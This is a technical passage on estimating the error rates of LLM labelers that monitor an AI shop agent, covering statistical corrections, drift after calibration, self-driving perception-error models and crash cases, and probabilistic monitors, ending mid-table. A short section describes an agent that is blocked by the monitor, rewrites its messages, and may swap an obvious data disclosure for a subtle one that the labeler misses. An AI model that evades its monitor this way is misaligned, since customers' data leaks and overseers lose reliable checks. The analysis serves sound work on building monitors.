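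The same idea works for measuring a classifier's errors. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide the data into groups, sample each group in proportion to its size, and favor likely errors within each group. They tested this on a classifier that misread 1% of handwritten digits. With 100 checked images, the mean squared error of the estimated error rate was about one-ninth of that from random sampling. The gain was much smaller on several other datasets, and on two of them, favoring likely errors without grouping worked better.

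*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a classifier that looks for rare paragraphs about wages. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten groups and reweighting them estimated the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) with a spread of 0.014 over 1,000 repetitions, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Once the shop knows its labeler's error rates, it can correct the frequency that the labeler reports. Let *θ* be the true share of messages that contain an event and *p* the share that the labeler flags. Flagged messages are either events that the labeler caught or clean messages that it flagged by mistake:

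*p* = (1 − *m*)*θ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

The denominator is Youden's index *J*. Suppose the labeler reports a verification in 2.78% of messages. With *f* = 1% and *m* = 10%, the true share is (0.0278 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 2%. The shop's 50-message conversations therefore contain one verification on average, although the raw labels give an average of nearly 1.4.

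Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to LLM judges and calculate its uncertainty. If the labeler has processed *N* messages, and the calibration set has *N*₀ clean messages and *N*₁ events, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (1 − *θ*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*N*₀ + *θ*²*m*(1 − *m*)/*N*₁] / *J*²

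The first term becomes negligible once the labeler has processed enough messages, but the other two shrink only if people check more messages. With 2,000 clean messages and 40 verifications in the calibration set, the 95% interval for the share of verifications runs from about 1.5% to 2.5%. Most of this uncertainty comes from *f*. For a fixed number of checks, the variance is smallest when the calibration set has about 16 clean messages per verification.

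In simulations with a judge that had error rates of 30% and 10%, Lee and colleagues found that their corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw labels almost never contained it, except at a few frequencies where the two kinds of error canceled out.

The correction becomes unstable when the labeler is poor, because it divides by *J*. An error of one percentage point in *p* shifts the result by 1.1 points when *J* = 0.89, and by 11 points when *J* = 0.09, the value Fiedler found for one judge of biology answers.

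When events are rare, a small error in estimating *f* can make the corrected share badly wrong, even with a good labeler. The shop's labeler flags a disclosure in 1.0018% of messages, almost all of them by mistake, and the true share is 0.002%. If the calibration set put *f* at 0.99% instead of 1%, the corrected share would be more than six times too high. If it put *f* at 1.01%, the corrected share would be negative. Estimating *f* to within 0.01 percentage points takes nearly four million clean messages. If staff read every flagged message anyway, the shop can avoid this problem by dividing the number of confirmed disclosures by 1 − *m*, which doesn't involve *f*.

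Analysts usually replace negative frequency estimates with zero. Kim and colleagues did so when they used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments by two reviewers were similar. It mislabeled three of 94 dissimilar pairs, so they estimated its false positive rate at 3.2%, and any reported frequency below 3.2% became an estimate of zero. But those three errors are compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%, so the cutoff is very uncertain.

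If the labeler reports no events, the formula returns zero or a negative number regardless of how many occurred. Zhang and colleagues point this out about the silent gate in their ordering agent's tests.

These problems have made some users cautious. Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected frequency, and apply the correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the reported frequency or when the labeler's bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment, first counts the violations that a program can verify. It applies the correction only to what an LLM judge finds in the remaining runs, and treats the corrected figures as a sensitivity analysis rather than the main result.

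### Estimators that use the checked sample differently

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need separate error rates. It subtracts the true frequency in the checked sample from the frequency the labeler reported there, then subtracts this difference from the reported frequency in all messages. Suppose staff check 2,040 random messages and find 40 verifications, while the labeler reported 56 in the same messages. The labeler overstated the frequency by 0.78 percentage points. If it reported verifications in 2.78% of all messages, the corrected estimate is 2%.

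A refinement called PPI++ starts from the frequency in the checked sample and adjusts it by

*λ* × (reported share in all messages − reported share in the checked sample)

where *λ* is chosen to minimize the variance. If the labeler is nearly useless, *λ* is close to zero and the result is close to the plain human count.

Estimators based on the efficient influence function (EIF), a statistical tool for finding the most precise estimator, reach the same precision by a different method. In the checked sample, 64% of the messages labeled as verifications were real verifications, as were 0.2% of the others. The estimator assigns each message in the full collection the percentage for its label and takes the average, which is again about 2%. Maximum likelihood, the third method, finds the values of *θ*, *f* and *m* that together make all the observed labels most probable.

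Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++, EIF and maximum likelihood are equally precise in large samples. Plain PPI is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is less precise still. With their formulas, the shop's 2,040 checked messages and an unlimited supply of labeled ones would give these margins of error:

| Method | 95% margin of error for a true share of 2% |
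|---|---|
| Human count only | ±0.61 percentage points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.52 |
| PPI | ±0.47 |
| PPI++, EIF or maximum likelihood | ±0.40 |

The differences are larger for poor labelers. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred, and used human votes for only a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons in each dataset. The models' *J* was between 0.14 and 0.46. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for the three best methods, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen.

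Correcting a labeler's output doesn't always give a better estimate than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a similar task, and none was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat a direct estimate from the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses maximum likelihood but restricts each error rate to an interval calculated from the human labels. On real datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Dividing the data by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. If the intervals exclude the true error rates, the estimate has a bias that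 more data won't remove. For rare events, this bias comes mainly from a wrong interval for the false positive rate.

None of these experiments shows that the methods work for events as rare as a disclosure. Chen and colleagues simulated frequencies from 10% to 90%. Shen and colleagues tried a frequency of 1%, with a judge that was right 99% of the time on both kinds of example. The root-mean-square error was about 12 percentage points with 25 human labels and still about 8 with 100. The average estimate was close to 2%, so a few runs must have been far off. A sample of 100 often contains one such event or none, which is too few to estimate a miss rate.

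### When conditions change after calibration

A calibration set describes the period and conversations it came from. Afterward, the event can become more or less frequent while the labeler's error rates stay the same, which is called label shift. The error rates can also change, for instance because customers write differently or the shop has updated the labeler's model.

The methods respond differently because each relies on a different quantity staying constant. In the table, the shop calibrated its labeler when 2% of messages were verifications and has not checked any messages since. In the first case, verifications fall to 1% of messages. In the second, they stay at 2% but the false positive rate doubles from 1% to 2%.

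| Method | What must stay the same | Estimate when the true share falls to 1% | Estimate when the false positive rate doubles (true share 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old human count | Frequency of the event | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| PPI | Gap between reported and true frequency | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| PPI++ or EIF | Share of real events among flagged messages, and among unflagged ones | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Both error rates | 1.0% | 3.1% |

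Rogan–Gladen is the only method that handles label shift correctly, as Lee and colleagues also found in simulations. It can therefore use a calibration set that deliberately overrepresents disclosures, if those disclosures are typical. The other methods require knowing how much more likely each example was to enter the sample. The maximum likelihood methods assume that the frequency of disclosures and both error rates are the same in the checked and unchecked messages, and the constrained version also needs correct limits.

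If the error rates change, Rogan–Gladen gives the worst estimate in the table. Fiedler showed how this can mislead a comparison of two models by calibrating a judge on one model's answers and using the same error rates for the other. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence but widened the interval to more than 100 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the difference roughly threefold.

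The shop would face the same risk if it calibrated its labeler on the current agent and then used it to decide whether a new agent discloses less. Fiedler recommends comparing *J* for the two models first. A clear difference is a reason not to share the calibration, but sharing can be unsafe even without one. On math questions, the data were compatible with equal *J* for both models, yet the correction still produced a confident 9-point difference between them, although they were almost equally accurate.

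A small new sample of trusted labels can show whether an old calibration still holds. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses such a sample to check whether the calibrated predictions are right on average for each new system. In the paper's experiment, the trusted labels came from GPT-5. A calibration made on one chatbot passed the check for three others but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose predicted scores were on average 0.31 too high. When the check fails, Landesberg and Narayan either recalibrate or decline to report a score.

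The smaller the sample, the larger a change must be for such a check to detect it. The shop would need about 1,000 clean messages to have an 80% chance of noticing that the false positive rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. An average can also hide changes that cancel out, such as an increase in both misses and false positives, so the shop should check the two rates separately.

### Corrected frequencies and individual alarms

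All of these methods estimate how often an event occurs in a collection of messages. They don't identify which messages the labeler got wrong. The shop may know that 64% of the reported verifications are real, but this figure applies equally to every message with that label. If the agent pays a refund after one of them, the monitor for Rule B still can't determine whether the customer proved their identity.

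Likewise, with a perfect correction under Rule A, the shop would know that about 100 of its 100,000 conversations contain a disclosure, but its staff would still have about 39,500 alarms to read. Dobi and colleagues keep the two uses apart at Pinterest, where labels from the measurement system never trigger action against content or users.

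## Perception error models in autonomous vehicles

Self-driving cars depend on classifiers in much the same way as the shop's monitor does. The car's perception system turns camera images, laser readings and radar echoes into a list of labeled objects, which a planner uses to decide how to drive. Engineers can prove that a planner is safe, but the proof assumes that the list is correct. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) notes that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping a safe distance and braking in time, can ensure safe driving only if perception is free of errors.

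Autonomous driving researchers have developed several ways to analyze the effects of perception errors. The field also has two well-documented crashes in which a rule acted on a wrong label.

### Replacing the sensors with an error model

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, write the problem as two equations. Let *W* be the objects that are really around the car, *OM* the "object map" that the perception system reports, and *E* the difference between them. The planner, or driving policy *DP*, then produces the car's response *R*:

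*OM* = *W* + *E*

*R* = *DP*(*W* + *E*)

The error *E* can be a missed object, an object that isn't there, a wrong class or a wrong measurement, such as an incorrect position. A perception error model (PEM) imitates the sensors and the perception software together. It takes the true objects as input and outputs an object map with errors like those of the real system. It has three parts:

- Φ describes the statistics of the errors and how they develop over time, such as how long a missed object stays missed.
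- Θ divides the car's surroundings into zones, because accuracy falls with distance and depends on which sensors cover an area.
- Γ describes conditions such as light and fog. Engineers can treat these as continuous variables or fit a separate Φ for day and night.

A perception error model (PEM) greatly reduces the computation needed for simulation. Testing the whole car would normally require the simulator to generate artificial camera images and laser readings, which is often too slow for real-time tests. With a PEM, the simulator takes its exact record of the objects in the scene, passes it through the error model, and sends the result straight to the planner. Piazzoni and colleagues did this with the planner of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and ran each experiment at least 30 times. They wrote the error models by hand instead of fitting them to a real perception system, so the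 experiments show which kinds of error affect this planner but not how often those errors occur.

In the first experiments, the car followed another vehicle to a red light while the model randomly removed that vehicle from the object map. The disappearances followed a two-state Markov chain, like the one for clustered label errors, and a typical gap could last up to ten seconds. The share of runs without a collision rose with the share of time the car detected the vehicle, but only up to about 75%. The length of the longest gap mattered much more. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if every gap was short.

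The other experiments involved a pedestrian. Random errors in the pedestrian's position made little difference to safety. In one scenario the car failed even with perfect perception, so the planner caused the failure. A different error was dangerous when the pedestrian was crossing the road. The car detected the pedestrian in every frame, but sometimes treated the detection as a new object. As the probability of this approached 50%, the planner could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, and the car did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues designed this test to imitate a real crash.

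### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software had recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
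| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

In the 2018 Uber test vehicle crash in Tempe, Arizona, the sensors detected the woman crossing the road in time. But according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

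This label led to a wrong prediction because the software ignored an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed. The software predicted an object's path from those positions and from a goal typical of its class. For example, the goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was normally to continue along that lane. The woman had been walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software treated her as a new object with no known movement. Objects labeled "other" had no goal either, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were.

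The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a second rule then suppressed braking for one second so that the software could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. At 43 miles per hour, the car covered about 19 meters in that second. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The rule traded response time for fewer false alarms, as does a monitor that waits for a second disclosure label.

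Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. It also replayed the sensor data through a newer version of the software. Uber reported to the NTSB that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The new version included other changes, so the replay doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history.

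The labels were only part of the cause. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down until about a second before the crash. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

### Checking labels for consistency

The perception system's labels in the Tempe crash contradicted one another, and a program could have detected this without knowing what the object really was. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha et al., 2022) cites the crash as a reason to write temporal rules about the labels themselves. One of its rules requires the perception system to classify each new object within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. In the paper's test on images from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, an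 object detector broke this rule by labeling the same person a cyclist in two frames and a pedestrian in the next.

Their program checks recordings after the drive and finds errors only when the labels are inconsistent. A detector that labeled the woman a bicycle throughout would pass. The shop could use a similar check for facts that stay the same throughout a conversation. If the labeler marks 14 Elm Street as the customer's own address in one message and someone else's in another, at least one of the labels is probably wrong. The check doesn't work for the disclosure itself, which may occur in a single message.

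### San Francisco, October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the first collision. The Cruise car later misclassified its own collision with the pedestrian as a side impact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the impact was frontal, and the pedestrian had by then fallen out of view of the car's laser-based object detection.

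According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the rule that acted on this label determined whether the car would pull over out of traffic or stay where it was after a collision. The response depended on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The side-impact label led the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* shows that a single subsystem both detected collisions and selected the response.

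The recall affected 950 vehicles, and Cruise told NHTSA that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut 24% of its workforce, according to Koopman (2024).

The mistake was serious because the two labels led to opposite actions with very unequal risks. Staying put unnecessarily blocks traffic, but pulling over with a person under the car can kill them. Staying put is therefore the better default when the type of collision is uncertain. The shop faces a milder version of this choice when the labeler is unsure about a verification. Withholding a refund annoys a real customer, but the shop can correct that, whereas it may never recover money paid to an impostor.

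### Calculating the probability that a car obeys a rule

Simulation estimates how often a car will break a rule. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, in *Leveraging Classification Metrics* (2021), showed how to calculate this for a simple car from the classifier's confusion matrix.

In their example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells, with a piece of sidewalk next to cell 57. The sidewalk holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. If there is a pedestrian, the car must stop at cell 56. Otherwise it must not stop there, and it must never stop at an earlier cell. At each step the classifier labels the sidewalk, with these probabilities:

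| On the sidewalk | Labeled "pedestrian" | Labeled "object" | Labeled "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The car treats every label as correct and can change its speed by at most one unit per step. After an "object" label, it slows to speed 1. After an "empty" label, it accelerates to its maximum speed. After a "pedestrian" label, it follows a controller that is proven to stop the car at cell 56 if the labels are correct.

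The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose what is really on the sidewalk, *x*.
2. For each state of the car, meaning its position and speed, work out which state comes next after each possible label.
3. Add up the probabilities of the labels that lead from state *s* to state *s*′. If *C*(*y*, *x*) is the probability of label *y* when *x* is on the sidewalk, then Pr(*s* → *s*′) = Σ *C*(*y*, *x*), where the sum covers the labels *y* that cause this move.
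4. Give the resulting Markov chain to a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates how likely the chain is to satisfy a temporal formula.

A wrong label here changes the car's speed and position, and therefore what the car can still do at the next step, whereas in the earlier calculation for Rule B it changed only the monitor's record of the conversation.

Suppose there is a pedestrian and the car starts at its maximum speed of 10. To stop at cell 56 it must slow down at every one of ten steps. For the first nine steps, either "pedestrian" or "object" will do, because both slow the car. The tenth label must be "pedestrian". The car therefore stops with probability

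(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 8.9%

(The paper prints 0.895, which has a misplaced decimal point.) A car with a maximum speed of 1 can stop in a single step, so only the label just before cell 56 matters. By the same reasoning, the car stops for a pedestrian with probability 10/15, or 66.7%. If the sidewalk holds an object, the car correctly drives on with probability 13/15, or 86.7%.

The example also shows why a measure of accuracy should give errors different weights. Labeling the pedestrian an "object" does no harm during the first nine steps, but a single "empty" label prevents the fast car from stopping in time.

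The researchers then varied the classifier's precision and recall for pedestrians. Recall is the share of pedestrians that the classifier labels correctly, or one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of "pedestrian" labels that are correct, here assuming that pedestrians, objects and empty sidewalks are equally common. If *p* is the precision and *r* the recall, the probability of labeling an object or an empty sidewalk "pedestrian" is *r*(1/*p* − 1)/2. The remaining pedestrians are split evenly between the labels "object" and "empty". These formulas give the following results for two opposite settings:

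| Outcome | Precision 90%, recall 60% | Precision 60%, recall 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Slow car stops for a pedestrian | 60% | 90% |
| Fast car stops for a pedestrian | 8.1% | 56.7% |
| Slow car drives past an object | 96.7% | 70% |

Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern for cars with a maximum speed of 5. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for pedestrians, and lower precision made it more likely to stop for no reason. No setting was best for all the rules, so the choice depends on how much worse it is to hit someone than to stop unnecessarily. It also depends on speed, because the fast car gains far more from higher recall than the slow one.

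The model assumes that nothing on the sidewalk moves, that the classifier is equally accurate at every distance, and that its errors are independent. If the errors were not independent and the classifier repeated its first label at all ten steps, the fast car would stop for a pedestrian 66.7% of the time instead of 8.9%.

### Error rates for different conditions

A single confusion matrix averages over conditions that may be very different. Watson, Alur and colleagues, in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), use a separate matrix for each condition. One of their examples is TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system for steering aircraft along taxiways. It uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centerline. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images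 but only 53.87% of dark ones.

Watson and colleagues divide a run into scenarios, each lasting a fixed number of steps under one condition. They summarize a scenario with two tables of probabilities. For each starting state, *A* gives the probability of finishing in each safe state, and *b* gives the probability of failing on the way. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

(*A*₁*A*₂, *b*₁ + *A*₁*b*₂)

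because the system either fails in the first scenario or survives it and fails in the second. For an aircraft that starts on the centerline and points straight ahead with at least 90% probability, the highest possible probabilities of straying too far were:

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
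| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Average of all images | Average of all images | 30.7% |

The average is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and much too low for a dark one. The order of conditions also matters, because an aircraft that drifts in the dark starts the bright stretch in a worse position.

The same method applies to conversations. Suppose the shop's labeler wrongly flags 0.2% of messages in English and 3% in Malay. With independent errors, the monitor for Rule A raises a false alarm in 9.5% of clean English conversations, 78.2% of clean Malay ones, and 55.6% of clean ones where the customer switches language halfway through. Using the average rate of 1.6% for every conversation would give about 55% in all three cases. Under Rule B, the order of the languages also matters, because only the labels before the refund can affect whether the monitor allows it.

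Watson and colleagues can still calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure when the order of the conditions is not known in advance. Suppose each scenario fails with probability at most *ε* whenever the system starts within a given set of conditions, and a system that survives the scenario is still within that set. Then the probability of a failure over *k* scenarios, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ. For bright taxiways alone, *ε* can be 1%, which gives a limit of 9.6% after ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark taxiways, the researchers used an *ε* of 30.6%, which gives a limit of 97.4% after ten scenarios, correct but too high to be of much practical use.

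### Jumps, noise and bias

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, combine three kinds of perception error in one model. "Jumps" occur when the detector loses an object or finds it again. Noise varies randomly from one reading to the next, and bias shifts readings by an unknown but limited amount. The perceived value at step *k* is

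*y*(*k*) = *Cᵢx*(*k*) + *Dᵢw*(*k*) + *Eᵢv*(*k*)

where *x* is the car's true deviation from its target position and speed, *w* is the noise and *v* the bias. The index *i* says whether detection is currently working, and a Markov chain determines when it changes. The matrices *C*, *D* and *E* determine how much of the true value, the noise and the bias reaches the controller.

Yan and colleagues derive a condition under which the average squared deviation stays within a limit in the long run, and they show how to design a controller that meets it. Roughly, the condition requires some weighted measure of the squared deviation to shrink on average at every step, apart from the effects of noise and bias, whether or not detection is working. This limit on the average is weaker than a guarantee that the car will never crash, because a small average still allows an occasional large deviation.

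Tests of the method used 200 simulated runs of one car following another. The detector lost the position of the car ahead 40% of the time, in gaps averaging 3.3 steps, or about 0.03 seconds. A standard car-following controller sometimes came close enough for a collision. Two controllers designed with the error model avoided this, and one settled quickly and smoothly at the intended distance.

These controllers use different settings when detection fails, so they need a signal that it has failed. This is a serious obstacle to using the method for text, because a labeler that misses a disclosure produces no such signal.

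### From perception errors to vehicle failures

Most perception errors don't cause accidents. Missing a parked car matters little if the road ahead is clear. Oboril and colleagues therefore count only errors that change the planner's safety decision, and combine them with the chance that traffic is in a state where such an error causes a collision. They distinguish between type I errors, which make a situation look more dangerous than it is, and type II errors, which make it look safer. The failure rate of the vehicle is

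*λ* = *λ*₁*p*₁ + *λ*₂*p*₂

where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are the rates of the two types of error, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of being in a situation where they cause a collision. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1/*λ*.

For highway driving, they considered only missed vehicles. A false alarm would have to cause more than a second of hard braking before it could lead to a severe collision. Drone recordings of German highways showed how often cars were close enough to the vehicle ahead for a miss to be dangerous:

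| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

Overall, cars spent 19.9% of the time in such situations, so about one serious miss in five would lead to a collision. Human drivers on German highways have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours. To average one million hours between collisions, a perception system could make a serious miss only about once in 200,000 hours.

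The researchers also ran the calculation in reverse, estimating a collision rate from the errors of an academic object detector on 1.4 hours of recordings. The detector had three serious misses, lasting 17 frames in total. Counting each frame separately gives 12.1 errors per hour (the paper prints "per second") and a severe collision about every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss as one error would give a severe collision every 2.3 hours. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out how long an error lasts, although Piazzoni and colleagues had found duration to be more important than frequency. The estimate is also deliberately pessimistic, since they assume that every missed vehicle is standing still. With only three misses, the true miss rate could be from about a fifth to three times the estimate.

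When the model is applied to Rule B, a violation goes undetected if the agent skips the verification and the labeler reports one anyway. If one refund in 1,000 is unverified and the monitor misses 17.4% of these, it misses a violation in about one of every 5,700 refunds. But multiplying the two figures assumes that the errors are independent. A customer who offers a convincing but insufficient proof of identity may mislead both the agent and the labeler. In the worst case, the labeler errs whenever the agent does, and the monitor misses every unverified refund, or one refund in 1,000. Driving has the same problem when heavy rain causes both missed vehicles and sudden braking.

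### Feedback from actions to later inputs

A car's response to one label affects what its sensors detect next. In the sidewalk example, a car that slows down gets more chances to label the pedestrian correctly before it reaches cell 56. Similarly, a monitor that blocks messages changes the rest of the conversation. The earlier calculations for the shop apply to a monitor that only writes to a log and so does not affect later messages.

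Suppose the agent must rewrite every message that the labeler flags until a version passes. The labeler misses 10% of disclosures, and half of the rewritten messages still contain the disclosure. If errors are independent, the probability that the disclosure eventually reaches the customer is

0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18.2%

If the shop ended the conversation at the first block, the probability would be 10%. Rewriting nearly doubles it, because the labeler could miss the disclosure in each new version. The agent may also replace an obvious disclosure with a subtle one. If the labeler misses 30% of the disclosures in rewritten messages, the probability rises to 30.8%.

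Feedback can also correct mistakes. Under Rule B, the monitor wrongly blocks 8.3% of refunds at step 20 after a single verification. If the agent responds by asking the customer the same verification question again, the refund stays blocked only if the labeler misses the second verification too. This happens for about 0.8% of verified refunds.

The shop therefore can't rely entirely on a calibration set from conversations in which the monitor blocked nothing. Such a set contains no rewritten messages or repeated verifications, and the labeler's error rates may differ on these. The shop also needs trusted labels from conversations with blocking switched on, including labels for drafts that never reached a customer.

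### What driving has and text often lacks

Physical objects persist from one camera frame to the next, so a detector that misses a car may well find it a moment later. Software can also fill in a short gap by assuming that the car kept moving as before. A planner can therefore tolerate a detection rate that would be unacceptable for events that occur only once. A disclosure, by contrast, may appear in only one message, and the surrounding messages don't show where it should have been, so a labeler that misses it may have no other chance to detect it.

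Driving researchers also have large public collections of labeled recordings, although even these have gaps. Oboril and colleagues found no public perception data set large enough for highways, so they used perception data from other roads. The distribution of speeds in their 150 hours of highway data still changed noticeably with each recording they added. A shop with one disclosure in 50,000 messages has far less data.

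Simulation can fill part of this gap. The shop could take conversations with trusted labels, change some labels at random according to an error model, and run the monitor on the result. This needs no calls to an LLM, so the shop could test millions of conversations cheaply. The three parts of Piazzoni and colleagues' model have rough equivalents in text. Φ would describe how long runs of errors last, and Γ would describe the language and topic. Θ, which represents zones around a car in their model, could record how many messages separate an event from the evidence needed to recognize it.

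The shop would still need correct labels to fit the model, and artificial conversations are a less reliable source of them than a driving simulator. A simulator places every object in the scene, so it can record each one's position. An LLM can write a conversation with a planted disclosure, but it may add others by accident, just as the answers in the study of factual errors contained errors that nobody had planted.

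## Monitors that track the probability of a violation

The monitors described so far take every label as correct. When the labeler reports a disclosure, the monitor for Rule A outputs *violated*, however unlikely the report is to be true. A probabilistic monitor instead keeps a probability for each state the conversation could be in and updates these probabilities after every label. It outputs a probability, such as a 14% chance that the agent has disclosed another customer's data. The shop then decides how high that probability must be before anyone acts.

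### One message under Rule A

The update uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Each label multiplies the odds that the event occurred by the label's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that label if the event occurred divided by its probability if the event did not occur. For the shop's labeler, the ratio is 0.9/0.01 = 90 for a positive label and 0.1/0.99 ≈ 0.1 for a negative one.

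One message in 50,000 contains a disclosure, so the odds start at 1 to 49,999. If several labelers with independent errors all flag the same message, the odds change as follows:

| Positive labels on the message | Odds of a disclosure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before labeling) | 1 to 49,999 | 0.002% |
| 1 | 90 to 49,999 | 0.18% |
| 2 | 8,100 to 49,999 | 13.9% |
| 3 | 729,000 to 49,999 | 93.6% |

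The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. The three models in the earlier panel share half of their errors, and all three wrongly flag the same 0.5% or so of harmless messages. These false alarms are 250 times as common as disclosures, so three positive labels raise the probability of a disclosure to only about 0.3%. Adding more models with the same shared errors would never raise it above 0.4%. When labelers' errors are correlated, the monitor must use the probability of the whole combination of labels, both with and without a disclosure.

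If a conversation contains at most one disclosure, at most one flagged message can be correctly labeled, so each additional flag adds roughly the same amount to the probability of a disclosure instead of multiplying it. In a 50-message conversation, one flagged message gives a 0.19% probability of a disclosure, two give 0.37%, and five give 0.9%. A shop that required a probability of 50% before raising an alarm would hardly ever raise one with this labeler.

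### Following a whole conversation

To follow a conversation over time, the monitor needs a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM describes a system whose state nobody can observe directly. It has a set of hidden states, a probability *P*(*s*, *s*′) of moving from state *s* to state *s*′, and a probability *O*(*s*′, *z*) of observing *z* in state *s*′. The monitor's probabilities for the hidden states are its belief, *b*. After each observation, the forward algorithm, also known as filtering, updates the belief in two steps:

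1. Predict the next state: *b*⁻(*s*′) = Σ *b*(*s*) × *P*(*s*, *s*′), where the sum covers all states *s*.
2. Multiply by the probability of the observation and rescale: *b*′(*s*′) = *b*⁻(*s*′) × *O*(*s*′, *z*) / *K*, where *K* makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the shop, the labels are the observations, and *O* comes from the confusion matrix. The hidden state must include the events in the current message and the true state of the rule's automaton. The probability of a violation is then the total belief over all hidden states in which the automaton has reached *violated*.

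Like the earlier calculation for Rule B, a filter combines the agent's behavior with the confusion matrix, but it uses the labels the monitor has actually received instead of averaging over every set it might receive. Assume again that the agent verifies the customer only once and that, until then, each message has a 10% chance of being the verification. If the labeler reports a verification in the first message, the report is either correct (9%) or a false positive (0.9%). Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 100% gives a 90.9% probability that the agent has verified the customer. If the labeler doesn't report a verification, the probability is 1.1%.

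If the agent issues a refund at step 20, the two kinds of monitor compare as follows:

| Verification labels in the first 19 messages | Ordinary monitor | Probability that the agent skipped verification |
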